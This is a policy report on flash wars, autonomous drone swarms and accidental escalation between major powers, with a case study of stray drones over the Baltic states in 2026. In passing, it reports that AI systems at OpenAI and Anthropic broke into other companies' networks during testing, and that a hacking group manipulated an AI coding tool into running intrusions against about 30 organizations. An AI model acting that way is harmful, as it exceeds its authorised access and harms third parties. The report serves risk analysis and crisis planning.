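# Flash wars and autonomous swarms: preventing an accidental attack from escalating between major powers

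## What flash wars and autonomous swarms are

A flash war is a conflict that interacting automated weapons start or widen before people can intervene. No flash war is on record. The idea rests largely on an analogy with stock markets. It has become more pressing because several armed forces are buying very large numbers of drones and paying for software that lets them act together.

An autonomous swarm consists of many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and act with little or no human direction after launch. An accidental attack happens when a weapon harms another state because it malfunctioned, an outsider took control of it, or someone launched it without authority. Such an attack could start a flash war, in which the victim's automated defenses respond within seconds, the first side's weapons respond in turn, and the two governments are fighting before either knows what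 happened.

### Swarms and large salvos

Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article for the Ukrainian defense outlet Militarnyi, distinguishes swarms from other drone raids by their coordination. News reports use the word more loosely, for almost any big drone raid. A hundred drones that leave together along preprogrammed routes are a large salvo, but they come much closer to a swarm if they exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behavior as a group. Drones that follow synchronized plans without communicating fall between the two. Such a raid can look like a swarm from the ground, but planners did all the coordinating before takeoff. The experts interviewed in 2025 by The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, count as few as three drones as a swarm if they coordinate on their own.

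Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, gave The Cipher Brief an example of what a full swarm might do. If it met air defenses, it could send some drones ahead to draw fire, then use the gap to reach its real target with the rest. No person would have ordered that first wave. To learn why a preset drone hit a particular building, investigators can compare its flight with the route its planners loaded. With a swarm, they would have to reconstruct the data its drones exchanged, even though some of those drones would no longer exist.

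"Swarm" here mainly means aerial drones, though ground vehicles and boats can form one too. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested four cooperating ground vehicles against simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. Groups of software agents in cyber operations raise a related problem, because there too the victim must work out who is behind an action that no person carried out step by step. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes one such operation, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool into running intrusions against about 30 organizations. BISI's summary of the case describes the human supervision as minimal.

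### What four armed forces have by late 2026

Ukraine has come closest to using real swarms in combat, though only with small groups of drones. By late 2025 its units had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Cipher Brief. With Swarmer's Styx system, an operator sets the mission and the target area. The drones can then divide scouting and striking among themselves, adjust their routes and make up for losses without a separate command for every decision. Veselov, writing in August 2026, mentions groups of up to twenty-five but classes all such use as tactical. Ukraine's most famous drone operation, the June 2025 strike on Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones, relied heavily on human direction and eighteen months of preparation, and was not a swarm attack.

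Russia uses attack drones in large numbers but with little coordination among them. Its factories produce thousands of long-range Shahed and Geran drones a month, and it launches them in raids of several hundred, mixed with decoys. Individual drones generally follow assigned routes, and Militarnyi found no public evidence that they reassign targets among themselves in flight, but they are increasingly networked. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) explains that Russian drones now carry mesh radios that relay signals from one drone to the next, extending a control link far beyond the range of a single transmitter. In one September strike on a Kyiv business center, one drone flew into the building while a second circled almost three kilometers up and relayed the video. Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026) puts the range of such control at up to 175 kilometers. The radios increase human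 control, because a pilot can now steer a drone all the way to its target instead of relying on a preset route.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Russian developers who used the company's models to write and test swarm software. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that the software could choose targets and order strikes without an operator, and that one of its target categories was "human." Anthropic judged the developers to be a small team of freelancers and could not confirm their claims of state funding. The account describes development and testing, not a weapon in service.

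The United States is further along in buying drones and organizing to use them than in developing swarms. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*), but even that many drones are not a swarm unless they can coordinate. The coordinating software is being developed separately. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a program begun in January 2026 that lets one person direct a fleet of different uncrewed vehicles. Other contracts seek automated coordination of hundreds or thousands of vehicles. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring procurement and operations together, with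 a target date of October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

China has publicly shown the most complete swarm hardware. In March 2026 state television broadcast a full demonstration of Atlas, which consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. In a state media report, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), the state electronics firm CETC says that Chinese swarms of identical fixed-wing drones can already change formation, plan paths and reallocate tasks by themselves. CETC has an interest in making this claim, so the problems it says it has not solved are more informative. These are combining air, ground and sea vehicles, picking out small targets against a cluttered background, and devising new tactics against an opponent who adapts. The chain of command may also hold China back. DroneXL's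 *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, complain that drone warfare moves too fast for the chain of command, and that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let junior officers decide.

On this evidence, none of the four can send hundreds of coordinating armed drones into a contested battle. That offers planners little reassurance, because the components exist and governments are paying to combine them.

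### How much control people keep

Military writers distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, from a human on the loop, who watches and can stop the machine. A Russian pilot steering a Geran drone by video is in the loop. An operator who gives a group of drones a target area and then supervises them is on the loop as long as the radio link works.

Official policy does not rule out either flash wars or autonomous swarms. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons allow people appropriate oversight of the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) reports that China called for a binding United Nations ban on autonomous weapons in 2016, and a year later issued the AI development plan on which it built its own autonomous weapons.

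Keeping a person in the loop may also add less human judgment than the phrase suggests. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton imagine an AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania, and proposes several responses. The commander has only minutes, which is too little time to check the warning against other sources, so approval could become a formality.

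An opponent can jam or spoof a drone's radio or satellite signals. Jamming blocks them, while spoofing replaces them with false ones so that the drone flies somewhere else. Either can send a weapon aimed at one country into another and cause an incident there, and military drones strayed over the Baltic states in 2026. Designers respond by making drones less dependent on outside signals. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that some Russian drones now compare the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain, which weakens the effect of satellite jamming. Such a drone is harder to divert, but if it can also finish its mission without a radio link, its own side may be unable to call it back.

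### The crash of May 6, 2010

The idea of a flash war is modeled on an event in the stock market. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a trader who wanted to protect a large holding of shares against a fall set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports, from the regulators' findings, that the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 50,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would offer 4,500 in the next, and if volume doubled, it would offer 9,000, even if the price was collapsing.

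High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, began trading the falling contracts back and forth. These trades raised the volume, and the seller's rule was to sell faster as volume rose, which pushed the price down further and set off more trading. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* records that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. People who stepped in made matters worse for a time, because frightened investors sold too. Staff of the two American market regulators published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The selling program did what its rule required, though Brown, Gould and Hamilton regard the definitive cause of the crash as still elusive, with technical glitches and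 a fragmented market also playing a part.

By April 2015, Defense One (2015) was using the crash as a warning about autonomous weapons interacting at high speed. Paul Scharre of CNAS developed the argument furthest. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he examined how weapons that choose their own targets could cause catastrophic accidents. Unlike one soldier's misjudgment, a software flaw is present in every copy, so Scharre's slides for NSI (2018) list failures that repeat across many systems, alongside unintended escalation. His book *Army of None* compares war to high-speed trading because, according to a review by AI and Faith, both involve fast contests between adversaries in complex, uncontrolled environments.

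Governments might accept such a risk because of competition. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre argued that armed forces do not necessarily want to remove people from decisions but may feel forced to. The interview's summary quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

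Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to stop runaway trading. After the crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange adopted a rule that halts all trading when a major index moves too quickly. The 2010 crash exposed the limits of an index-wide halt, and the markets added breakers for individual stocks. Circuit breakers work because every trade passes through a venue that the exchange controls, so it can stop all buyers and sellers at once without needing their agreement.

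"Battlefields lack these fail-safes," Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). A government can halt its own swarm if the communications link holds, but it cannot halt its rival's, and the side that pauses first may lose whatever the other then hits. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes a treaty that would build a common pause into all automated weapons, triggered when the fighting grows faster than a set threshold. The article concedes that an aggressor might learn to stay just under that threshold. No treaty could undo the deaths in the first minutes of a flash war, whereas share prices recovered within the afternoon of the flash crash.

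The 2010 stock market flash crash shows that automated systems can amplify one another's actions faster than people can follow. It is not direct evidence about weapons, and whether they would interact in the same way is disputed.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence or extent. Sacks, a Marine Corps reserve officer, separates two kinds that no one intends.

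Accidental escalation occurs when a conflict grows because of an event that no government ordered. For example, false satellite signals could lead a swarm across a border during an exercise. If the swarm destroyed a radar station there, the neighboring country might respond by shelling the launch site.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but crosses a line it didn't know the other side had drawn. Sacks describes a naval blockade of autonomous vessels set to attack any foreign craft that comes within a fixed distance. If the blockading side hasn't made that distance known, a rival might send a patrol inside it as a routine show of presence and lose the patrol to the swarm.

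Escalation is deliberate when, for example, a government orders a swarm to attack an airfield knowing that its rival will see the strike as widening the war.

To the people under attack, all three may look the same at first. Working out who caused an attack and whether they meant to is called attribution, and it usually takes longer than a missile battery needs to fire back. Governments can speed up attribution with an incident channel, a standing line for reporting and asking about unexplained military or AI incidents. They can also practice crisis transparency, which means telling the rival, and sometimes the public, what went wrong, with evidence that can be checked. Incident channels and notice of military exercises are both confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Each government's own steps belong in a response plan, a written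 sequence of who decides, who calls whom and what forces may do after an unexplained attack.

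## Tracing how a swarm accident could become a war

To plan a response, governments need to map how an accident could spread. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), asks them to do this before a crisis and to discuss which systems they value most and which acts they would find especially escalatory. Nuclear-armed states acknowledge the danger in their published strategies, but Wan notes that they too often call it unpredictable or uncontrollable, which lets them avoid examining their own doctrines and investments.

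The map can trace one swarm accident through four stages. During detection, the receiving side's sensors pick up the drones, and its crews or software classify them. Automated defenses then jam the drones or shoot at them under rules commanders wrote in advance. In the counter-response, forces on either side strike back, perhaps at the launch site or the battery that fired. In the political decision, leaders choose whether to widen the fight, hold or stop.

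The last two stages can happen in either order. If a local commander needs permission from the capital to strike back, leaders decide while the damage is only some wrecked drones and perhaps a radar, but when standing orders allow an immediate strike, the fighting has already started by the time leaders decide anything.

### Four starting points

Suppose forty armed drones from country A turn toward a radar station just across the border in country B. B's screens would look much the same whether the drones had malfunctioned, an outsider had diverted them, a rogue officer had launched them, or A's commanders had ordered the turn.

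A malfunction could be as simple as a corrupted map that puts the border ten kilometers too far east. B's radar detects the drones as they cross, and its battery opens fire automatically. Nobody has died yet, and B has only defended its own airspace. The danger grows if the surviving drones' software classifies the battery as a threat and sends part of the swarm to attack it. If the battery's crew died, B's leaders would face pressure to retaliate. The American think tank Brookings points out that AI-enabled weapons used in the retaliation could also fail, so one accident can lead to another. A's leaders would at least have a true explanation and flight records to support it.

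If a third party took control of the drones or misled them with false signals, A's operators might see normal readings and learn of the raid from B. B's defenses would react as they would to a malfunction, but the political stage would be harder to manage because A's leaders would truthfully deny ordering an attack while B displayed the wreckage of A's drones. Strategists call a nuclear war "catalytic" when an outsider sets it off between two other powers, and *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) applies the idea to autonomous systems. An outsider who wanted a war could also spread false evidence afterward. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Wan recounts, mainstream media on both sides broadcast AI-generated stories of successful strikes and captured territory, and India's armed forces spent substantial resources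 countering such material.

Unauthorized launch becomes easier when one person can direct many weapons. Forty crewed aircraft need at least forty pilots, any of whom could refuse an unlawful order, but a single operator might send forty drones. B's defenses would again fire at what they detected. Investigators who recovered a drone would find that someone had planned its route to the radar station, just as they would after an attack A's government had ordered. To explain the raid, A's leaders would have to admit that they had lost control of part of their forces, and they might hesitate while B decided whether to strike the launch site.

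Drones that work perfectly can cause the same crisis. During an exercise on A's side of the border, the swarm might practice regrouping and head toward B's radar station for half a minute. If B's software classified this as an attack run, B's defenses might fire across the border. A would then see an unprovoked attack on its exercise, and its own automated defenses might fire back. A's operators would have received no warning prompting them to intervene, because nothing had gone wrong on their side.

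In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that a document circulating in the military described the ship, then in the Middle East, as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had generated the document with a large language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026). No swarm took part, and people controlled every weapon. There was also time for someone to check the report,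 because an interception at sea takes far longer to prepare than a missile battery takes to fire.

The person best placed to stop the forty drones early depends on the cause.

| Starting point | Who can stop it early | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A's operators, by recalling or disabling the drones | A broken radio link |
| Takeover or diversion | B's air-defense commander, by firing only at the drones and blocking any automatic strike on A | Standing orders to hit the launch site |
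| Unauthorized launch | Others in A's unit, if launching takes a second person's approval | A system that one person can arm and launch |
| Correct behavior that B misreads | B's duty officer, by calling A before the defenses fire | Firing rules that leave only seconds, or nobody at A's end of the line |

Whatever the cause, B's leaders can still decline to retaliate, provided that their standing orders have not already made the choice for them.

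### When every drone fails alike

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables or misdirects many units at once. The US Navy had such a failure in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats. Boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril, rejected their inputs and automatically went into idle. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that reproduces part of the Wall Street Journal story that made the episode public that November, *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), describes the drifting boats as a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked overnight, towing boats to shore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

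Independent faults would almost never produce such a result. If each of 30 boats had a one-in-ten chance of failing independently, a dozen or more would fail together in about one launch in 65,000. If the boats share software, one bad instruction or flaw is enough to cause that many failures.

The same arithmetic can mislead the side that sees a swarm coming. An officer in B who spots one drone off course can easily believe it has malfunctioned. Forty drones on one heading look deliberate, because forty separate faults would scatter them. But if all forty carry the same corrupted map, the officer can infer almost nothing about A's intent from their number. To recognize this, the officer would need to know how A's drones share software and data, which A keeps secret.

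Two other American accidents in mid-2025 involved systems that worked poorly together. In a July test off California, a drone boat stalled, and while officials scrambled to fix a software glitch, a rival manufacturer's boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Jeans, reporting for Reuters, attributes both accidents to software failure and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. People were present both times but could not react fast enough.

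No group of boats attacked the wrong target in these trials. The boats that failed together in May 2025 stopped, which is the safest thing a boat can do. Designers have a harder problem with aircraft, because a drone that shuts down in flight will fall.

The Navy has also made progress since the 2025 trials. Sandboxx reports that drone boats running Lattice struck a decommissioned American warship during the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026. The trials are therefore better evidence of how groups of vehicles can fail than of how often they will.

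### A simple model of the exchange

A simple model helps explain why a few minutes could matter so much. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any weapon or exercise. Suppose that each side's automated forces answer every attack with one *g* times as large, and that a new response comes every 30 seconds until people pause the forces. If the first attack has size 1, the first response has size *g*, the second *g* × *g*, and the *n*th *g* to the power *n*.

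With *g* = 1.2, each response is 20 percent larger than the attack before it. The twentieth response, after ten minutes, is about 38 times the size of the first attack. If people pause the exchange after two minutes, the fourth and last response is about twice the size of the first attack. With *g* = 0.8, the responses shrink and the exchange dies out. The table gives all sizes as multiples of the first attack.

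| *g* | Response at 2 minutes | Response at 10 minutes | All attacks added up at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 38 | 225 |
| 1.5 | 5.1 | 3,325 | 9,974 |

Neither side has to be aggressive for *g* to exceed 1. If each side intends to inflict only as much damage as it has suffered but overestimates that damage by a fifth, *g* is 1.2. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article draws a similar lesson from the flash crash, in which responses that each seemed rational together caused a disaster.

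The two sides may also follow different rules, in which case the exchange shrinks if the product of their multipliers is below 1. If A answers with 1.5 times what it receives and B with 0.6 times, the product is 0.9, and each full round is 10 percent smaller than the last. One government can therefore damp the exchange alone if it is willing to answer with less than it received, by enough to keep the product below 1.

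In the model, either side can also end the exchange by absorbing one attack without responding, since the other side's machines then have nothing to respond to. This is too optimistic, because real forces follow campaign plans as well as rules for returning fire, and a commander who sees the enemy pause may attack again.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It assumes unlimited weapons. If the first attack consisted of 10 drones and each side had 200 ready, B would run short at the eleventh response, five and a half minutes into the exchange. The model also leaves out interception. If defenses stopped a third of every attack and each side responded only to what got through, a *g* of 1.2 would fall to 0.8. It also leaves out travel time, which for many weapons is much longer than 30 seconds.

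### How the fighting could reach nuclear forces

A single number for the size of an attack doesn't account for what it hits. One drone that destroys a critical radar could do more to widen a war than fifty that land in a field.

Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, a condition specialists call entanglement. B's radar station might track drones and aircraft but also help to warn of nuclear missiles. A's swarm could destroy it by mistake, or because A's planners thought of it only as part of B's air defenses. B's leaders would then be less able to detect an incoming nuclear strike just when they most feared one. Command networks raise the same problem if orders to conventional and nuclear units travel over the same satellites or cables. Leaders who believe a rival is about to destroy their nuclear forces, or cut their communications with those forces, may feel they must use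 the weapons or lose them. Wan cites a 2018 article by James Acton on how the vulnerability of command-and-control systems raises the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war.

Ukraine's drone strike on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 is Wan's main example. The apparent targets were long-range aircraft that had been launching conventional cruise missiles, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. Russia had to judge whether Ukraine had meant to weaken its nuclear forces and whether Western governments had helped, although Ukraine reportedly had not told the United States beforehand. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but Russian officials did not, and none followed. The case supports both sides of the argument, because cheap drones reached nuclear forces during a conventional war, but leaders who had time to consider the attack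 did not treat it as the start of a nuclear one.

A smaller country's accident could draw in the nuclear powers in the same way. Wan notes that in 2024 Russia widened its nuclear doctrine to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear-armed one. North Korea, Wan adds, adopted a similar provision in 2022. If a non-nuclear NATO member's swarm strayed into Russia and damaged a base, Russian leaders would have to judge whether the alliance had supported the attack.

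Precedents would give governments little help in interpreting a swarm accident. Wan warns that two governments without a shared idea of normal behavior can judge the same operation very differently, and that ministries within one government can also disagree. Planners tracing how an accident could lead to war should therefore ask the defense ministry, the foreign ministry and the nuclear command separately which losses each would interpret as preparation for a nuclear strike.

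### The parallel loop between cyber defenses

Automated cyber defenses could also form a loop, in which each response arrives almost instantly. Suppose B's software detects an intrusion, traces it to a server in A, and breaks into that server to disable it. A's defenses detect the break-in, classify it as an attack, and disable a server in B. If a third party had taken over A's server and used it for the first intrusion, the two governments would be fighting over something neither of them did.

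Biddle describes disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine internal testing. These incidents resemble a swarm leaving its assigned area, but they did not involve two automated defenses attacking each other.

The cyber loop also depends on defenses that strike back. If software only disconnects an infected computer, the other side has no attack to respond to. A government can break the loop on its own side by letting its defenses isolate machines automatically while requiring a person to approve any intrusion into a foreign network.

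Digital and physical attacks can still worsen each other. Wan reports that cyber operations during the Russia–Ukraine war have affected satellite infrastructure and triggered false missile alarms. On the map, a false alarm belongs to the detection stage, where an automated air defense might act on it. A cyber defense that shuts down a network under attack could also cut operators off from their own swarm just when they need to recall it.

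Governments also disagree about when a cyber operation counts as a use of force. A series of small intrusions might together provoke a military response, even if none would do so alone. In 2021 the United States and Russia held initial talks about putting nuclear command and communications networks off limits to cyber operations, and Wan suggests building on those talks.

### Reasons to doubt that a flash war would happen

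Most weapons take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour covers 1.5 kilometers in 30 seconds and takes more than half an hour to travel 100 kilometers. An exchange as fast as the one in the model could occur between ships in a narrow strait, between drones already over the same battlefield or between computer networks. Two countries firing at each other's bases from long range would usually have minutes or hours between strikes.

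That time helps only if people use it. If B's rules allow a counterstrike as soon as its radar detects the swarm, B's weapons may be in the air before A's have landed. Competition could push governments toward such rules. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar," both meaning combat too fast for people to follow. In such a war, people might lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end the fighting. CNAS treats this as a possible future. Because travel times differ, it would probably come to some kinds of combat long before others.

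Leaders can also refuse to retaliate. Zachary Burdette, Karl P. Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American research organization, consider more broadly how AI could lead to war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Four of their six paths concern why a government might choose war: a shift in the balance of power, fear of a rival's future strength, cheaper aggression and unrest at home. The other two are closer to a flash war. AI could take unintended military actions through an accident or loss of control, or it could give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

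The four researchers conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms limit the risk further. Russian officials' restraint after the bomber strike fits that view, as does the discovery of the error about the Chinese ship.

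This objection is strong against the idea that one stray swarm would cause a world war, but weaker against the possibility of a short, deadly exchange that ends when leaders take charge. Most of the restraints that RAND's researchers list take effect when political leaders decide how to respond, and automated defenses may have fired several times by then. In one RAND war game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

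AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. A Lawfare podcast discusses why this agreement does not entirely remove the concern. The person who orders a launch may still have inaccurate information. For example, after a swarm had destroyed a warning radar, a leader could order a launch because of a false alarm.

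Much of the case for flash wars is also conditional. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sets out the usual reasoning that AI could change how states see the balance of power, planners could rely on brittle recommendations, and fast weapons could cause inadvertent escalation.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of human checks among the possible dangers, but expects that AI's effect on stability may change as armed forces gain experience with it. However, they gain most of that experience with their own systems, and have few chances before a crisis to see how their automated defenses and a rival's would react to each other.

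## A real case to plan from: stray military drones over the Baltic states in 2026

From March 2026 onward, dozens of Ukrainian military drones launched at Russian ports on the Baltic Sea strayed into Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, all NATO members. This is the closest real case to an accidental swarm attack. Air forces had minutes to decide whether to shoot, and ministers had to explain incursions by another country's drones while Russia accused their governments of helping to launch them.

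The ports handle nearly 40 percent of Russia's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The shortest route to them from Ukraine runs past the eastern borders of Latvia and Estonia, according to European Pravda's *Russia threatens Baltic states for supposedly allowing their airspace to be used* (2026), so a small heading error can take a drone over the border. A drone flying ten kilometers from the border, with its heading off by five degrees toward it, would cross after about 115 kilometers, or less than 40 minutes at 180 kilometers an hour.

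### The crashes of March to May

The first drone came down on March 23 near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania, probably during a raid on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026), a commentary for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, reports that Lithuanian radar had not detected it. Two days later, one drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia without disrupting the power supply, and another crashed in Latvia. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports three more in Finland. Two fell on March 29, and border guards found the third on a frozen lake on April 1.

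On May 7 two drones flew in from Russia and hit an oil depot in Rezekne, a Latvian city about 40 kilometers from the border. An officer who examined the site said at least one had carried a warhead. C4ISRNET, an American defense news outlet, reported that the drones damaged four empty storage tanks and injured nobody. Searchers were still looking for the second drone's crash site that evening. The next day police established that it had hit the depot too, according to BB.LV's *The second drone has been found* (2026).

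Latvian officials first said that they had held fire because they could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings below. Defense Minister Andris Sprūds then reversed that position, saying the armed forces had a duty to shoot such drones down. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said he had lost her trust, and he resigned on May 10. His party left the coalition (Hallam, 2026, *Latvia scrambles NATO jets in latest Baltic drone alert*), and Siliņa resigned a few days later because she no longer had a majority. The drones were not the only cause, since the coalition was already fragile and elections were four months away. But two people lost their posts partly over an accident that hurt nobody, which gives their successors a reason to shoot sooner.

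### Interceptions, misses and false alarms

A Romanian fighter made the first interception over Estonia on May 19. The next day Lithuania declared its first red alert, which means an immediate threat to life. The president, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament took shelter, and Vilnius Airport suspended flights, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania sounds air alarm for first time due to suspected drone threat*. A NATO fighter searched for the drone and found nothing. The object had vanished from radar, and a Lithuanian general could not say whether it had crashed or left the country.

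French jets shot down a drone over Latvia on June 8, the first interception there, as LRT's *Lithuania-based French NATO fighter jets shoot down a drone over Latvia* (2026) reports. NATO fighters destroyed another over Latvia on August 14. Italian jets made the first interception over Lithuania on September 15. President Gitanas Nausėda said the next day that the drone was most likely Russian, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026).

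Defenders also responded to things that were not drones. Helsinki Airport stopped flights for several hours on May 15, but the Finnish armed forces later concluded that nothing had entered their airspace. Lrytas' *Kaunas provided more information on the downed drone* (2026) lists two Lithuanian alerts, one in June for a weather balloon and one on September 13 for a flock of birds. Birds can fly fast enough, and reflect radar well enough, to resemble a small drone. Daily Baltic's *Defense minister demands answers after drone incident* (2026) reports that radar had also detected an unidentified object crossing the border at about 4 a.m. on the day of the bird alert, and that Defense Minister Robertas Kaunas wanted to know why it had drawn no similar response. Lowering the alert threshold to catch more drones will also cause more false alarms from birds.

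The hardest night was November 10 to 11, when Ukrainian drones set fire to the Russian port area of Ust-Luga. One drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, crossed briefly into Poland, turned back and continued through Latvia into Estonia. NATO jets found it near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, and held fire because of the buildings below. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). The remains of one missile were found in northern Lithuania. Latvia also held fire to protect civilians. About ten reports of balloons that night led to restrictions on airport landings.

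The alerts continued to the end of the month. On November 27 Latvia launched an interceptor drone at an intruder, and the interceptor returned to its launch site. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reports that the military did not say where the intruder had come from or whether it had been destroyed.

The times below come from official statements and news reports on five of the incidents.

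| Date and country | First recorded sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 7, Latvia | Emergency calls from Rezekne at about 3:30 a.m. | Nobody fired |
| June 8, Latvia | Public alert at 9:18 a.m. | French jets shot the drone down within about an hour |
| September 15, Lithuania | Detection at about midnight | Italian jets shot the drone down at about 12:20 a.m. |
| October 18, Lithuania | Radar track at about 6 a.m. | Fighters activated at 6:15 a.m. but could not see the object in bad weather |
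| November 11, Lithuania | Detection at about 1:20 a.m. | Jets held fire over Kaunas, then failed twice |

The September interception took about 20 minutes, or forty of the 30-second steps in the simple model of escalation. That gave people time to make every decision. In the same time, a drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour could cover 60 kilometers, enough to take it from the Russian border to well beyond Rezekne.

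### Estonia's count

Estonia has published the most exact count. Defense Minister Martin Herem said in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) that Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times on 12 days and that six had fallen on its territory. Most stayed for only minutes. Herem compared the 39 entries with the thousands of drones that attacked Russian targets near Estonia in the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 2 percent strayed into Estonia.

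The 39 entries average just over three for each of the 12 days, so the drones tended to stray on the same days. One jammer affecting several drones at once would produce that pattern, but so would large raids, because more drones could stray.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts episodes, not aircraft, from the start of 2025 to late May 2026, and includes both Russian and Ukrainian drones. At least 15 of the 24 episodes took place in 2026.

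### Why the drones went astray

Most officials blame Russian jamming and spoofing. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Russia relies heavily on electronic interference because it has too few conventional air defenses for the number of drones Ukraine sends. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced interference in the Baltic region to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, both beside known Russian electronic warfare units. This is good evidence that Russia disrupts satellite navigation in the region, but weaker evidence that interference diverted any particular drone, because Kaliningrad is hundreds of kilometers from the Russian border with Latvia and Estonia.

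Ukraine goes further and accuses Russia of deliberately steering the drones into NATO countries. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said Ukrainian investigations had "proved" the diversion was deliberate, and Lithuania's foreign minister has made the same accusation. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung questions the claim that Russia systematically takes over and redirects drones. Ukraine also has an interest in making this accusation, since it shifts the blame from Ukrainian route planners to Moscow.

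Wreckage may not show whether someone led a drone into Latvia or it got lost there, because the debris can be the same in both cases. A surviving record of the false positions the drone received would help more, especially if those positions had shifted steadily in a way that drew it westward.

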